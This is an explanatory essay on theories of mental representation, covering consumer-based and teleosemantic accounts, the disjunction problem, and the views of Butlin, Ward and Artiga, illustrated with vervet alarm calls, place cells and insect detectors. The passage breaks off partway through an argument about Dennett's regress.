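# Downstream use and representation: what makes a state a representation, what fixes its content, and when it gives reasons

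## What representations, content and misrepresentation are

A mental representation is a state inside an animal, person or machine that is about something, usually something in the outside world. Cognitive scientists use these states to explain how creatures perceive, remember, plan and find their way. Many other inner states affect what happens next but are not about anything. Many philosophers think a state is a representation because of how downstream systems use it, and that this use also determines what the state is about.

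A textbook example of representation is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which differ for different predators. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, played recordings of the calls when no predator was about. The monkeys ran into trees at the leopard alarm, looked up at the eagle alarm and looked down at the snake alarm. So the eagle alarm seems to be about eagles. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, a technical word with no special connection to doing things on purpose. The vehicle is the physical thing that carries it, here a low-pitched burst of sound. The content is what the vehicle is about and how things would have to be for the representation to be right, which here is roughly that an eagle is near. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, also describes a producer, which creates the representation, and a consumer,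 which uses it. The calling monkey is the producer, and the monkeys that look up are consumers. When a representation is inside one animal, the producer and consumer are both parts of that animal. For example, the producer might be its visual system and the consumer the system that plans its movements.

Adult vervets give the eagle alarm mainly to martial eagles, but infants give it to many kinds of bird. An infant that calls at the wrong bird seems to have made a mistake. This is possible only if the call still has the content that an eagle is near when no eagle is. A misrepresentation is a representation that keeps its content while being false or inaccurate.

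The call might also be an order. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) point out in *Vervets revisited* that the early experiments left it unclear whether an eagle alarm referred to a kind of raptor, an escape strategy or both. Descriptive content is about how things are and is true or false, while directive content is about what to do, and the consumer either carries it out or fails to. Some representations may have both.

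The vervet case is also more complicated than textbooks suggest. Using acoustic measurements alone, Price and colleagues could match 98.7 per cent of female calls to the right predator, but the figure fell to 71.4 per cent when they added similar-sounding calls from fights. Listeners use context to resolve some of the ambiguity. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played male alarm barks to eight adult females, once during a clash with a neighbouring group and once in quiet conditions. The females looked towards the speaker for less time during the clash, presumably because they attributed the bark to the fighting. The sample is small, but one of the researchers had also seen this use of context lead listeners to disregard a correct alarm. During an earlier clash, monkeys at the front spotted a jackal and gave the alarm,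 but those further back barely reacted, though the jackal was stalking one of them.

Alarm calls are signals between animals, but most of the philosophical dispute is about states inside a single animal. Place cells are a standard example. These are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory and navigation, and each fires mostly when the animal is in a particular spot. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson and colleagues (2020) trained mice to collect a reward partway along a track, then stimulated place cells for the start of the track when the mice had reached the middle. The mice ran past the reward zone more often than when the experimenters stimulated cells for the reward location, and on those runs they licked less in the zone. It is natural to describe such a mouse as wrong about where it is.

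### Two questions

Natural descriptions tend to conflate two questions that Ramsey (2007) separates in *Representation Reconsidered*. The first is what makes a state function as a representation at all, and the second is what gives a representation its particular content. Ramsey calls answering the first "the job description challenge", and illustrates the difference with a compass. The needle's dependence on magnetic north is the obvious source of its content, but the needle serves as a representation because travellers consult it to find their way. Someone may know exactly why the needle depends on magnetic north without knowing that travellers use it.

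Ramsey argues that a scientist who posits a representation must explain, in causal or computational terms, what it does that is recognisably representational, and how its content bears on the way the system uses it. Without that account, the state may be a mere cause, an inner event that produces an effect without being about anything. Similarly, a biologist who posits a pump in some organ, but explains that it works by absorbing a chemical, has described a sponge instead. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, gives the example of a motoneuron, a nerve cell running from the spinal cord to a muscle. Its firing makes the muscle more likely to contract, but Ward argues that it just triggers the contraction and doesn't represent a command to contract.

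A theory of representation faces the liberality problem if it counts too many things as representations. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that an entity X designates Y, relative to a process P, if P takes X as input and P's behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey replies that his digestion takes a cold beer as input and then behaves differently depending on what he had for lunch, but the beer does not designate his lunch. Ward reports Robert Rupert's argument that a scientific notion of representation need not match the everyday one, in which case such odd-sounding results count for less against a theory. Martínez finds wide agreement only at the extremes: river pebbles are not representations, and some activity in the visual brain probably is. Cases in between, such as vervet monkeys' alarm calls, are disputed.

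### Why correlation answers neither

The obvious first proposal is that a state represents whatever it correlates with. In the usual formulation, a state A indicates a condition B when A makes B more probable:

P(B | A) > P(B)

This relation is real and measurable. According to *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, scientists can estimate a rat's position accurately from the firing of just 50 place cells. But the relation is also symmetric, since multiplying both sides of the condition by P(A) gives P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), where A and B are interchangeable. If place-cell firing indicates the rat's position, then the position also indicates the firing, yet nobody thinks the position represents the firing.

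Correlation is also too common to settle which states are representations. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that on a purely informational view, a person's heart rate represents their excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age, and a forester can read them, but Martínez remarks that nothing in the tree does.

Correlation alone also fails to fix content, because any one state correlates with many things. Certain cells in the visual cortex fire when a bright patch lies beside a dark one. Their firing correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects, and with a small element of a texture, and Baker and colleagues think the correlations don't determine which of these the cells represent. Their other example is a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image and at first reaches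 left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where the object is. But each location still produces its own distinct state, so the flip loses no information, and measuring information alone would not reveal the error.

Philosophers have long called the relation that correlation captures "natural meaning". Smoke in a forest naturally means fire, and measles spots naturally mean measles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that natural meaning cannot be false. If there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Thoughts are often false, so their content must be something other than natural meaning.

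### The disjunction problem

Causation at least has a direction. Dogs cause thoughts of dogs, and thoughts of dogs do not cause dogs. A causal theorist might therefore propose that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory, and the difficulty he pressed against it from 1984 onwards, the disjunction problem, has shaped the field since. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the case of a horse that sets off the "dog" state in bad light. Step by step, with D for the state, the problem is this:

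1. Dogs reliably cause D. By the rule, D represents dogs.
2. One evening a horse, dimly lit, causes D. The animal whose brain it is has apparently taken a horse for a dog.
3. That verdict requires D to represent dogs and not horses, since otherwise D would be correct.
4. But the horse was no fluke. Horses in poor light cause D as reliably as dogs do, so by the same rule they belong to what D represents.
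5. D therefore represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. There was such a thing in front of the animal, so D was correct and nobody made a mistake.

Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, states the problem generally in terms of a symbol's extension, the set of things to which it correctly applies. To apply a symbol falsely is to apply it to something outside its extension, but the rule puts everything that reliably causes the symbol inside its extension. The more regular a mistake is, the more surely the theory counts it as correct. An infant vervet that gives the eagle alarm to every large bird would, on this account, be giving a correct "large bird" alarm. The problem also arises without any error. A thought about platypuses can lead to a thought about cows, and the second thought would then, under the rule, mean "cow or platypus-thought". Cummins, in *Covariance II*, notes the converse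 difficulty that some cats fail to cause the symbol for cats.

The natural repair is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, in good light and at a reasonable distance, which rules out horses. According to the Stanford entry, Fodor objects that this still leaves too many candidates for what D represents. Even in good light, a dog causes D by way of a pattern on the retina, so D might represent the pattern. It might also represent dogs-in-good-light rather than dogs. He also objects that even if D means dog when the light is good, the repair doesn't explain why it still means dog in the dark, which is where the mistakes happen. Someone also has to decide which conditions are normal. Martínez argues that if scientists decide, the result is a theory of what brain activity represents for scientists, when the aim was to learn what it represents for the animal.

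### Functions, levels and lent meaning

The biological notion of a function seems well suited to this. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the most common account, a part's function is what past selection favoured it for doing, though many philosophers also allow functions that come from learning or design. A part can fail to perform its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin, which is malfunctioning because secreting melatonin is still its function. Likewise, if D has the function of occurring when a dog is present, then its occurrence is an error when a horse sets it off at dusk, however regularly that happens.

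Teleosemantics is the family of theories that derive a state's content from the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Ruth Millikan gave the first full formulation in 1984, and in her version the consumer, the system that uses the state, fixes its content. Boghossian doubts that any such theory solves the disjunction problem, because facts about function "go soft" just where the problem arises. Selection may have favoured a state for responding to dogs or for responding to anything dog-shaped, and the history of selection may not settle which. This is a worry about indeterminacy, which occurs when the facts a theory cites don't single out one content among several candidates.

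It also matters whether a state belongs to the whole agent (personal-level) or to a part of the agent (subpersonal). A person's belief that it is raining is personal-level. Activity in their early visual cortex is subpersonal, and they usually know nothing of it. The belief can be a reason-giving representation, which means that its content counts, for the person who has it, in favour of taking an umbrella. The cortical activity may have content and help to produce the belief without being one of the person's reasons for anything.

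A road sign or a percentage mark means what it does because people treat it as having that meaning, and philosophers call this kind of aboutness derived intentionality. A thought, such as Ramsey's example of the thought that Columbus is the capital of Ohio, seems to have its meaning without anyone assigning it, which philosophers call original intentionality. Daniel Dennett denies that original intentionality exists, but most theories of mental content try to explain it. Alarm calls are harder to classify. They are public signals, like signs, but some philosophers of animal communication explain their content without deriving it from the thoughts of the monkeys that call.

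### What a user contributes

If driftwood on an empty beach happens to lie in the pattern of a route to a nearby lake, Ramsey holds that it represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. The idea that a representation is always a representation for someone goes back to the American philosopher Charles Peirce, and it creates a problem for any science of the mind, which Dennett stated in 1978. If every representation needs a user who understands it, then representations in the brain need a user in the brain, with beliefs and goals of its own. Those beliefs and goals are also representations, so they need a further user, and the explanation never ends. Dennett proposes breaking the inner user into simpler and simpler parts until none of them has to understand anything. This leaves the question of what a part that understands nothing could contribute to turn a mere cause into a representation.

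The answer depends on what "using" a state means. Researchers use the word in several senses, often conflating four properties that Baker and colleagues distinguish. First, a state can carry information. Second, the information can be useful, meaning that it bears on the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls, for example, is not normally useful to a rat looking for food. Third, the information can be in a usable format, meaning that downstream systems could readily extract it. The retina's output contains enough information to identify the objects in view, but not in a usable format, because extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Fourth, the system can actually use the state, so that it affects behaviour at once, or memory and behaviour later. A brain might hold useful information in a usable format and never use it, so the fourth property does not follow from the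 other three.

Actual use itself has weaker and stronger senses. If a state is used whenever it has some effect downstream, then the muscle uses the motoneuron's firing, and the liberality problem returns. Teleosemanticists also require a consumer with a function that the state helps it perform. Using a state as a reason is more demanding still, because the user is the whole agent and the content has to count in favour of something from that agent's point of view.

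## Which downstream systems turn a state into a representation

On Millikan's theory, a state is a representation when it stands between two cooperating devices, a producer and a consumer. The producer's biological function is to make states of that type under certain conditions. The consumer's function is to respond to such states by changing its behaviour in a way that selection favoured because it tended to succeed under those conditions. Clouds are not representations, because nothing has the function of making them as signs of rain. Contractions of the biceps are also excluded, because the forearm bones that the muscle pulls do not have the function of responding differently to them. The requirements apply to types of state, so an alarm call that no other monkey hears is still a representation.

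The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that this is still too liberal, and his first example is a flintlock pistol. The flint and steel have the function of striking together to make a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and the powder has the function of exploding when the spark touches it. The spark therefore has a producer and a consumer, but it would be odd to say that it represents to the powder that someone has pulled the trigger.

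Butlin's second example, taken from Peter Schulte, is biological, so Millikan could not dismiss it by saying that her theory covers only biological functions. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. Butlin assumes for the sake of argument that only one kind of stimulus causes the release and that only vasopressin makes the kidneys respond. On these assumptions, the hormone works much like the spark and meets all of Millikan's requirements.

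Butlin supports his intuition with an argument about explanation. To explain how the kidneys keep the blood at a healthy concentration, one could say that vasopressin is a signal to the kidneys that represents high concentration. One could also say that high concentration causes the release of vasopressin, that vasopressin causes the kidneys to retain water, and that the kidneys and the organ that releases vasopressin both have the function of working this way. Butlin thinks the second explanation is just as informative, even though it doesn't use the concept of representation. He allows that vasopressin might still be a very simple representation of little explanatory interest, but the argument gives a reason to look for a narrower class of states that we understand better once we know they are representations.

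Ramsey makes a similar complaint about neuroscience. Researchers often treat a brain cell as representing whatever reliably activates it, and he calls a state in this role a receptor. Ward reports Ramsey's comparison with the immune system, which reacts reliably to infections but doesn't have the job of representing them. *Representation Re-construed*, which defends the scientists, repeats some of the odder results that Ramsey draws from the receptor idea. A gun's firing pin would represent whether someone has pulled the trigger, and rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen. Requiring a consumer rules out the iron, which has none, but it doesn't rule out the firing pin, for the same reason that it doesn't rule out the spark.

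### Stricter requirements on the producer

Kim Sterelny, Tyler Burge and Schulte look for the missing requirement upstream, in how an animal produces the state. Their idea depends on distinguishing proximal stimuli, which act directly on the sense organs, from distal conditions in the world. A predator can cast very different patterns of light on a bird's retina, depending on where it stands and how bright the day is. A visual system with perceptual constancy produces the same state in response to all of them. On this producer-side proposal, a state is a representation only if the system that produces it has the function of responding to a single distal condition through many different proximal stimuli, each of which indicates that condition. Schulte uses this requirement to build a definition, but Burge doesn't, because he thinks representation is a basic psychological kind that nothing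 simpler can define.

The proposal includes an account of what representations explain. The piping plover, a small shorebird, performs a distraction display when it sees a predator. The light that reached the bird's eye could explain a particular display, but the bird would also have displayed if the predator had stood somewhere else and the light had been different. Saying that the plover saw a predator captures what all these cases have in common. Vasopressin release has no similar variety of stimuli to unify if, as Butlin assumes, only one kind of stimulus ever causes it.

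Butlin accepts that constancy might be enough to make a state a representation, but he denies that it is necessary. When honeybees smell a particular flower in the hive, they fly to places where they have found that flower before. A bee probably detects the scent without constancy, using a simple transducer, which turns one kind of stimulus (here a certain mixture of chemicals at the antennae) into an internal state. But the bee uses this state in a sophisticated way. The flight depends on the bee's memory of where the flowers grow, rewards can change how the bee responds, and the bee can make the same flight for other reasons. If we explain a flight to some chrysanthemums by saying that the bee represented their scent, we imply that it also had information about where they were, which is true and informative.

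More generally, how hard a thing is to detect has little to do with how flexibly an animal should respond to it, so evolution can pair a crude detector with a system that uses its output flexibly. Burge could reject the example, since he thinks smells don't usually give rise to perceptual representations. But he would then have to classify the bee's scent state as nonrepresentational, like vasopressin, even though the bee combines that state with memory and learning and the kidneys do nothing similar with vasopressin.

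### Active consumers

If the bee's scent state is a representation because of how the bee uses it, we still have to say which kind of use matters. Butlin starts by distinguishing active from passive consumers. In some ant species, a chemical alarm signal makes other ants rush towards its source. Butlin thinks the ants are active consumers because they *do* something in response to the signal, even though the response is stereotyped. The gunpowder is passive because something merely happens to it.

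Butlin's main example of a passive consumer comes from the silk tree, which folds its leaves at night. Two kinds of chemical, the leaf-opening and leaf-closing factors, act on potassium channels in the pulvinus, a joint at the base of the leaf. Potassium flows in or out of the joint's cells, water follows, and the cells swell or shrink, which moves the leaf. The tree's internal clock controls the amount of each chemical, so the chemicals carry information about the time of day. The joint responds to them appropriately but seems no more active than the gunpowder. Butlin tries three ways of making the contrast between active and passive consumers precise.

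The first proposal, **one-many independence**, is that a consumer must be able to respond to the same state in more than one way. The different responses must all be part of its function, since almost anything can respond differently by breaking. The silk tree's actual joint fails this test. But suppose the tree also made a substance that blocked the effect of the leaf-closing factor and kept the leaves open. The joint would then have two proper responses to the factor, depending on whether the blocker was present, and would pass the test. Yet the joint would be just as passive as before, and whenever the factor did close the leaf, it would do so in the same way. The test may also exclude too much. If the ants always rush towards the source of an alarm, they fail it, although Butlin wants to count the alarm as a representation.

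**Many-one independence.** The second proposal is that the consumer must be able to produce the same behaviour in response to other inputs. Ants pass this test easily, because they turn and run for many reasons. (The test has to concern basic movements like these, since only an alarm can cause an ant to "respond to an alarm".) This is closer to what Butlin wants. If an ant can run without the signal, then explaining how it runs doesn't explain how it comes to run at the right moment. Outcome values, which are patterns of brain activity discussed below, presumably pass both tests, since the same value can contribute to different actions and the same action can have different causes. But a small change to the hormone example raises a problem for this test too. Suppose a second organ detected high blood concentration and released its own hormone, with the same effect on the kidneys. The kidneys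 would then pass the test, even though vasopressin would act on them exactly as it does now. Similarly, the silk tree would pass if a second chemical also closed its leaves.

**Separate mechanisms.** Butlin's third proposal divides the consumer into parts. It uses two definitions:

- The *minimal sensitive mechanism* for a state is the narrowest mechanism whose function includes behaving differently depending on whether the state occurs.
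- The *minimal generative mechanism* for a behaviour is the narrowest mechanism whose function is to generate an output that, in the right context, constitutes that behaviour.

A state meets the condition if these two mechanisms are separate for at least one behaviour the state causes. Butlin counts mechanisms as separate when neither is a component of the other. They can still share parts and belong to the same larger mechanism.

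In the silk tree, the narrowest mechanism sensitive to the leaf-opening factor is the set of potassium channels. The narrowest mechanism that opens the leaf is the whole joint, because the swelling of a single cell isn't enough to open it. The channels are part of the joint, so the two mechanisms are not separate. The same is probably true of vasopressin, and adding a blocker or a second hormone wouldn't make the mechanisms separate. In the ants, one mechanism detects the alarm chemical and stimulates the motor system, which then produces the running. The main evidence that these are separate is that ants make the same movements in response to many other things.

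The third proposal also explains why it is useful to call the state a representation. Butlin identifies mechanisms by their functions, so a separate generative mechanism must have its own function, which is to produce the behaviour in response to some input other than the state in question. We can therefore explain how an ant runs without mentioning the alarm, while the alarm's content helps to explain how the ant comes to run when running is appropriate. With vasopressin, the same process explains both how the kidneys retain water and how they come to do so at the right time.

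Butlin suggests that the condition may be sufficient for being a representation, and leaves open whether it is necessary. But it may count more states as representations than he intends. In many heating systems, an electric current from the thermostat operates a switch, which starts a boiler that a timer can also start. The switch and the boiler seem to be separate mechanisms, and both have functions given to them by their designers, so the current seems to qualify. Some philosophers would accept this result, but *Representation Re-construed* gives the thermostat as a standard example of something that merely indicates.

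Butlin's own hard case comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Activity there can represent how rewarding an action's possible outcomes would be, and Butlin calls these representations outcome values. Other prefrontal activity represents which actions lead to which outcomes. The brain combines the two to work out a value for each action, then initiates the action with the highest value.

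Whether outcome values meet the condition depends on which behaviour we say they cause. If the behaviour is working out the values of actions, they probably don't meet it, since the same subsystem is sensitive to outcome values and does the calculating. If the behaviour is the whole animal's movement, they do meet it, because prefrontal areas select the action and the motor cortex, cerebellum, motor neurons and muscles carry it out. Butlin favours the second description, partly because it fits his condition. That is weak support, because a test of the condition needs an independent way to decide what the behaviour is.

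### States that direct action

Most of these examples are states that carry information about the world. Ward asks the same question about directive states, which shape what a system does. She argues that Ramsey's receptors have a directive counterpart, the *trigger*, which reliably causes a specific behaviour without representing anything. One example is the motoneuron that makes a muscle contract. Another, which she borrows from the philosopher Carolyn Price, is the heart. Its contractions make the blood distribute oxygen and nutrients around the body, but it would be strange to say that they tell the blood to do so.

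Ward thinks representations help a system keep something constant while other things vary. In perception, the same internal state can occur despite changes in the stimulus. For directive states, the outcome should stay the same while the behaviour changes. She proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it can make a specific causal contribution to some outcome through different behaviours. She calls such a state *decouplable* from any particular behaviour.

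A state of the premotor cortex, a brain area that prepares movements, might make a monkey grasp an object with different finger movements depending on the object's shape or where the hand starts. Such a state helps to explain how the monkey manages to grasp such different things, and Ward counts it as a representation. The state only has to be *able* to produce different movements. It would still count if it had always produced the same one, as long as it would have produced a different one had the animal lost a finger. The state's contribution must also be specific, meaning roughly that small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum help a person throw a ball by keeping the body balanced, but this doesn't make them commands to throw.

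Ward notes that her condition resembles the one-many independence that Butlin rejects, but his counterexample doesn't seem to affect her condition. In the imagined silk tree, the leaf-closing factor sometimes leads to closed leaves and sometimes to open ones, so the outcome changes with the behaviour. Ward requires several routes to the same outcome, and the factor has only one way of closing a leaf.

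Price also connects directive content with flexibility, but on one reading of her view, what matters is that a movement serves different functions on different occasions. A person might raise an arm to greet a friend or to shade their eyes. Ward objects that this makes internal workings irrelevant. A bacterium's flagellum, the whip-like tail that drives it, sometimes takes it towards food and sometimes away from danger, and this could be true however simple the bacterium is inside. Price's view also implies that a navigation system has no directive content if its only function is to bring an animal back to its birthplace to mate. Ward thinks it could have some. If one state inside the animal makes it swim in water and fly in air, that state helps to explain how the animal reliably gets home.

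The most serious difficulty for Ward is how to count behaviours. A motoneuron meets its muscle at many junctions, and releasing chemicals at one set of junctions could count as a different behaviour from releasing them at another. A heart beating 80 times a minute could count as behaving differently from one beating 90 times. If we divide behaviours this finely, every trigger becomes a representation. Ward points out that theories based on perceptual constancy have the same problem, since an object a millimetre further away could count as a new stimulus.

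Ward sketches two replies. The first is that the explanatory context determines which differences matter, and scientists rarely care which junctions were active. But then the same state might be a representation in one context and not in another. The second is that two behaviours differ only if a consumer treats them as different. This brings back the question of which consumers count, and Ward admits that the reply could become circular. She develops neither reply fully, so for now her condition is clearest in cases like grasping, where everyone would agree that the behaviours differ.

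A second objection comes from models of signalling that go back to the philosopher David Lewis. In these models a sender observes the state of the world and produces a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts on it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, explain that for Lewis a signal is more like a description if the receiver has more discretion over what to do, and more like a command if the sender has more. Many later theorists have concluded that a signal is more directive the more tightly it controls behaviour, which seems to be the opposite of what Ward says. She replies that these theorists assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. If tight control made something a representation, the heartbeat would be a command to the blood. She adds that some of them may have in mind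 a tight connection to an outcome that different movements can bring about, and in that case they agree with her.

The third objection is that neuroscientists often attribute motor commands and goals to states that don't meet Ward's condition. She accepts this and says that many of these attributions are mistaken. She cites surveys in which researchers were themselves unsure when to describe brain activity as representing something. Those surveys were mostly about sensory states, and they support the need for some clear criterion, but not necessarily Ward's.

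### Whether brains contain consumers

Everything so far assumes that we can find consumers inside the brain. The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that individual neurons qualify. She argues that a receiver of meaningful signals must be able to use them to get rewards from its environment, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. Neurons carry much correlational information, but a single neuron has little or no access to what its signals mean about the world outside the animal. Cao concludes that representing the world requires the whole organism as a receiver, and that any particular group of neurons contributes only a little.

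Planer and Godfrey-Smith arrive at a related doubt by asking how well the brain fits Lewis's model. In the model, the sender follows a rule that matches signs to states of the world, and the receiver follows a rule that matches acts to signs:

sender: states → signs

receiver: signs → acts

Each rule exists partly because of the other. On this view, being downstream is not enough to make something a receiver. The clearest examples are between organisms, where the two parties are distinct and the sign is something passive that takes little effort to produce, such as a sound. Hormones fit this pattern quite well. Neural activity fits it less well, because neurons don't just pass signals along but also filter what they receive and generate new patterns of activity.

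This contrasts awkwardly with Butlin, whose standard example of something that isn't a representation is a hormone. The two views are compatible, since a hormone can have a clear sender and receiver without the word "representation" explaining anything further. But a clear sender and receiver are then a poor guide to which states Butlin's condition will include. Planer and Godfrey-Smith treat fit with the sender-receiver model as a matter of degree. They also warn that people are so used to words, maps and diagrams that they readily see senders and receivers in systems that only partly resemble them.

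A computer writes a record to memory and later reads it, and a person can do the same with a diary. According to Godfrey-Smith, in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, many neuroscientists think that experience instead leaves traces in the brain that usefully affect later behaviour, though nothing reads them. Randy Gallistel and Adam King disagree, and argue that brains couldn't do what they do without a memory they can both write to and read from. A critic replied that the brain has a "write-only" memory, and Gallistel answered that there would be no point in writing something the brain could never read. Godfrey-Smith suggests that "write-activate" is a better description of the critic's view. If that view is right, a memory trace can be useful without having a distinct consumer.

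Godfrey-Smith raises the same problem for the maps that rats use to find their way. He points to psychological evidence and a computational model suggesting that a rat has no map-reader distinct from the map. Millikan accepts that there may be no reader, but replies that producers and consumers can share components and play several roles at once. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) summarise the exchange in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Millikan.

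Butlin's reply is similar. His condition requires only that the mechanism sensitive to the state be separate from the mechanism that generates the behaviour. The consumer doesn't have to be separate from the producer or from the representation. For the honeybee, it is enough that the motor system that produces the flight neither contains nor belongs to the mechanism sensitive to the scent. We don't have to find the part of the brain that consumes the scent state.

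This works well when the behaviour is a movement, but less well deep inside the brain, where the main effect of one state is often to change another. Outcome values met Butlin's condition only when the behaviour was something the whole animal did. In practice this brings him close to Cao, since both identify representations in an organism's parts by looking at what the organism does.

### The case for accepting a liberal theory

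Another response to the liberality problem is to deny that it is a problem. Artiga argues in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many simple detectors are genuine representations. A detector, in his sense, is a mechanism that responds to a specific kind of stimulus with a specific effect, usually an innate one. His view goes further than Millikan's, who accepts detectors as representations but only as a limiting case, in the way that zero is a limiting case of a number.

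Artiga's main example is a cricket escaping from a bat. Each of the cricket's ears has 60 to 70 receptor cells, and about a quarter of them respond mainly to high-pitched sound, including the ultrasound that hunting bats emit. These cells activate a neuron called AN2. Experimenters have found that AN2's firing is necessary and sufficient to make the cricket steer away. Artiga argues that the firing represents a bat, and that this content explains why AN2 is wired to cause steering. He uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between what triggers a behaviour and why the animal has the wiring that produces it. Ultrasound triggers AN2 on a given night, but AN2 causes steering rather than some other movement because its firing tended to coincide with bats in the past.

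He also argues that attributing content is useful to scientists. Researchers who assumed that AN2 carries a message went on to ask which features of its firing carry it, and they found that rapid bursts predict the cricket's behaviour while isolated spikes do not. Different ant species recognise dead nestmates by different chemicals and respond in different ways, by burying, scattering or eating them, but we can group the mechanisms together because all of them detect corpses. The detectors can also be wrong. A living ant normally gives off chemicals that prevent other ants from treating it as dead, and if it stops doing so they carry it out of the nest.

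Nicholas Shea's account of representation requires a system to produce its results robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. Many detectors may fail to do this. Artiga, who is otherwise sympathetic to Shea's account, replies that robustness makes success more frequent, but that content can explain a success whether or not the system is robust.

Artiga uses the pheromone trap to answer those who say that a causal explanation would do just as well as a representational one. A male moth flies to its death because the trap smells like a female. No female is present to cause the flight, so he thinks we need the content of the moth's internal state to explain what it did. A close parallel with vasopressin makes the example less decisive. Doctors can give patients synthetic versions of this hormone, which make the kidneys retain water whatever the concentration of the blood. We could say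 that the drug misinforms the kidneys, but it seems just as good to say that it acts on a mechanism that evolved to respond to the natural hormone. We can likewise say that the trap releases a chemical that acts on a mechanism in the moth, which evolved because following that chemical usually led to females.

Artiga expects this answer and replies that if teleosemantics is true, having content just is having the right functions and correlations, so an explanation that mentions them is already an explanation in terms of content. This reply applies to Butlin, whose rival account of the kidneys appeals to biological function. But Artiga assumes that those functions are enough for content, which Butlin disputes, so neither side can win this part of the argument just by comparing the two explanations.

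Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, avoids the impasse by asking only when detectors become *mental* representations, taking no position on whether detectors in general are representations. First, the detector must belong to a system whose interacting parts explain intelligent behaviour. Second, its contribution must depend partly on its connection with the things it detects. Third, it must have acquired or kept its role through distinctively cognitive processes. One of his examples of such a process is backpropagation of error, which trains a network by working backwards from its mistakes to adjust its connections. Vasopressin might then be a representation of some kind, but it wouldn't be a mental one, because the regulation of water by the kidneys isn't intelligent behaviour. This account makes mental representation depend on the system as a whole rather than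 on the immediate consumer, and Rupert still needs a principled account of which processes are cognitive.

*Representation Re-construed* also looks to the whole system, but makes the answer depend on the observer. It proposes that scientists attribute representations only to things they see as organisms, with goals and mechanisms for pursuing them. People readily see a frog this way but rarely a gun, which is why nobody says that a firing pin represents the trigger. Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans around an MIT laboratory, falls in between. This is a plausible account of how scientists talk, but it describes the person attributing the representation more than the state itself.

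Artiga and Butlin probably disagree about fewer cases than their general positions suggest. Crickets presumably steer for many reasons besides avoiding bats, so the mechanism that steers a cricket is probably separate from the one sensitive to AN2. By the standard Butlin applies to ants, AN2's firing would then be a representation, as Artiga says. They are more likely to disagree about the Venus flytrap, another of Artiga's examples, which closes when an insect touches the hairs inside its leaves. The parts that respond to the hairs may well belong to the mechanism that closes the trap, as the potassium channels belong to the silk tree's joint.

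## What a downstream system must be able to tell apart

Butlin's condition is about how a mechanism that behaves differently when a state occurs relates to the mechanism that moves the body. Other accounts require the downstream system itself to make finer discriminations. Roughly, they require it to distinguish representations from non-representations, but this can mean at least four different things.

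Some cells in the visual brain fire mostly when a face is in view. A region downstream of these cells might just respond differently when they fire and when they don't. It might also distinguish firing caused by a stimulus from random background firing. It might distinguish firing caused by a face in the world from firing caused by the brain's own activity, such as imagining a face. Or it might recognise the firing as a representation, something that is about a face and could be wrong.

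A region could filter out random firing without being able to tell a seen face from an imagined one, and it could do both without recognising that the firing is about anything. Different theories also appeal to different abilities. For Millikan, a bare difference in response is part of what makes a state a representation. The requirements to filter noise and to tell seeing from imagining come mostly from theories of conscious perception. Recognising that the firing is about something would be a condition on being a representation, but requiring it leads to an infinite regress. None of these proposals is mainly about what makes content determinate, although one attempt to escape the regress has consequences for content too.

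### Responding to a state and filtering out noise

Millikan's theory requires only that the consumer respond differently when the state occurs, and the gunpowder and kidney examples suggest that this isn't enough to make a state a representation. But a theory of use can hardly drop this requirement, since a system that behaved the same whether or not a state occurred would not be using the state.

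Filtering noise takes more. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, points out that face cells sometimes fire spontaneously as fast as they do when a face is in view. A downstream system that reacted to all of this activity would keep reacting to faces that weren't there. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model perceptual decisions, suggests how to avoid this. The system takes the current activity, x, subtracts the average activity when nothing is there, μ, and divides by the usual spread of the noise, σ:

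z = (x − μ) / σ

The downstream system treats the activity as a signal when z is above some threshold. A low threshold catches faint stimuli but lets through more noise, and a high one does the opposite. The raw firing rate would be a poor guide because it also depends on the condition of the sense organs. Michel thinks it more plausible that the brain relies on assumptions about its noise than that it tracks the noise.

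Simple animals may do something similar without a special monitor. Whatever is downstream of the cricket's AN2 neuron presumably ignores some stray activity, since only its rapid bursts predict steering.

Michel is explaining a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, in which this kind of filtering helps determine what we consciously perceive. The filtering is not a test of which states are representations. Michel describes spontaneously active face cells as carrying the representation of a face even though there is no face, so the firing is a representation before anything filters it. This seems right, because if passing the filter made the firing a representation, a faint but accurate signal that the filter blocked would never have been about anything.

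### Recognising a representation as a representation

Someone who reads a map knows that it is a map. If we think of the brain's consumers as map readers, it is natural to say that a state is a representation only if something downstream recognises it as one. Peirce's idea that a representation is always for someone can suggest this, though few philosophers would accept it in so strong a form. The trouble is the regress of inner users that Dennett described, which we can set out in steps:

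1. A state is a representation only if some consumer recognises it as a representation.
2. To recognise a state as a representation, a consumer must have a second state that is about the first.
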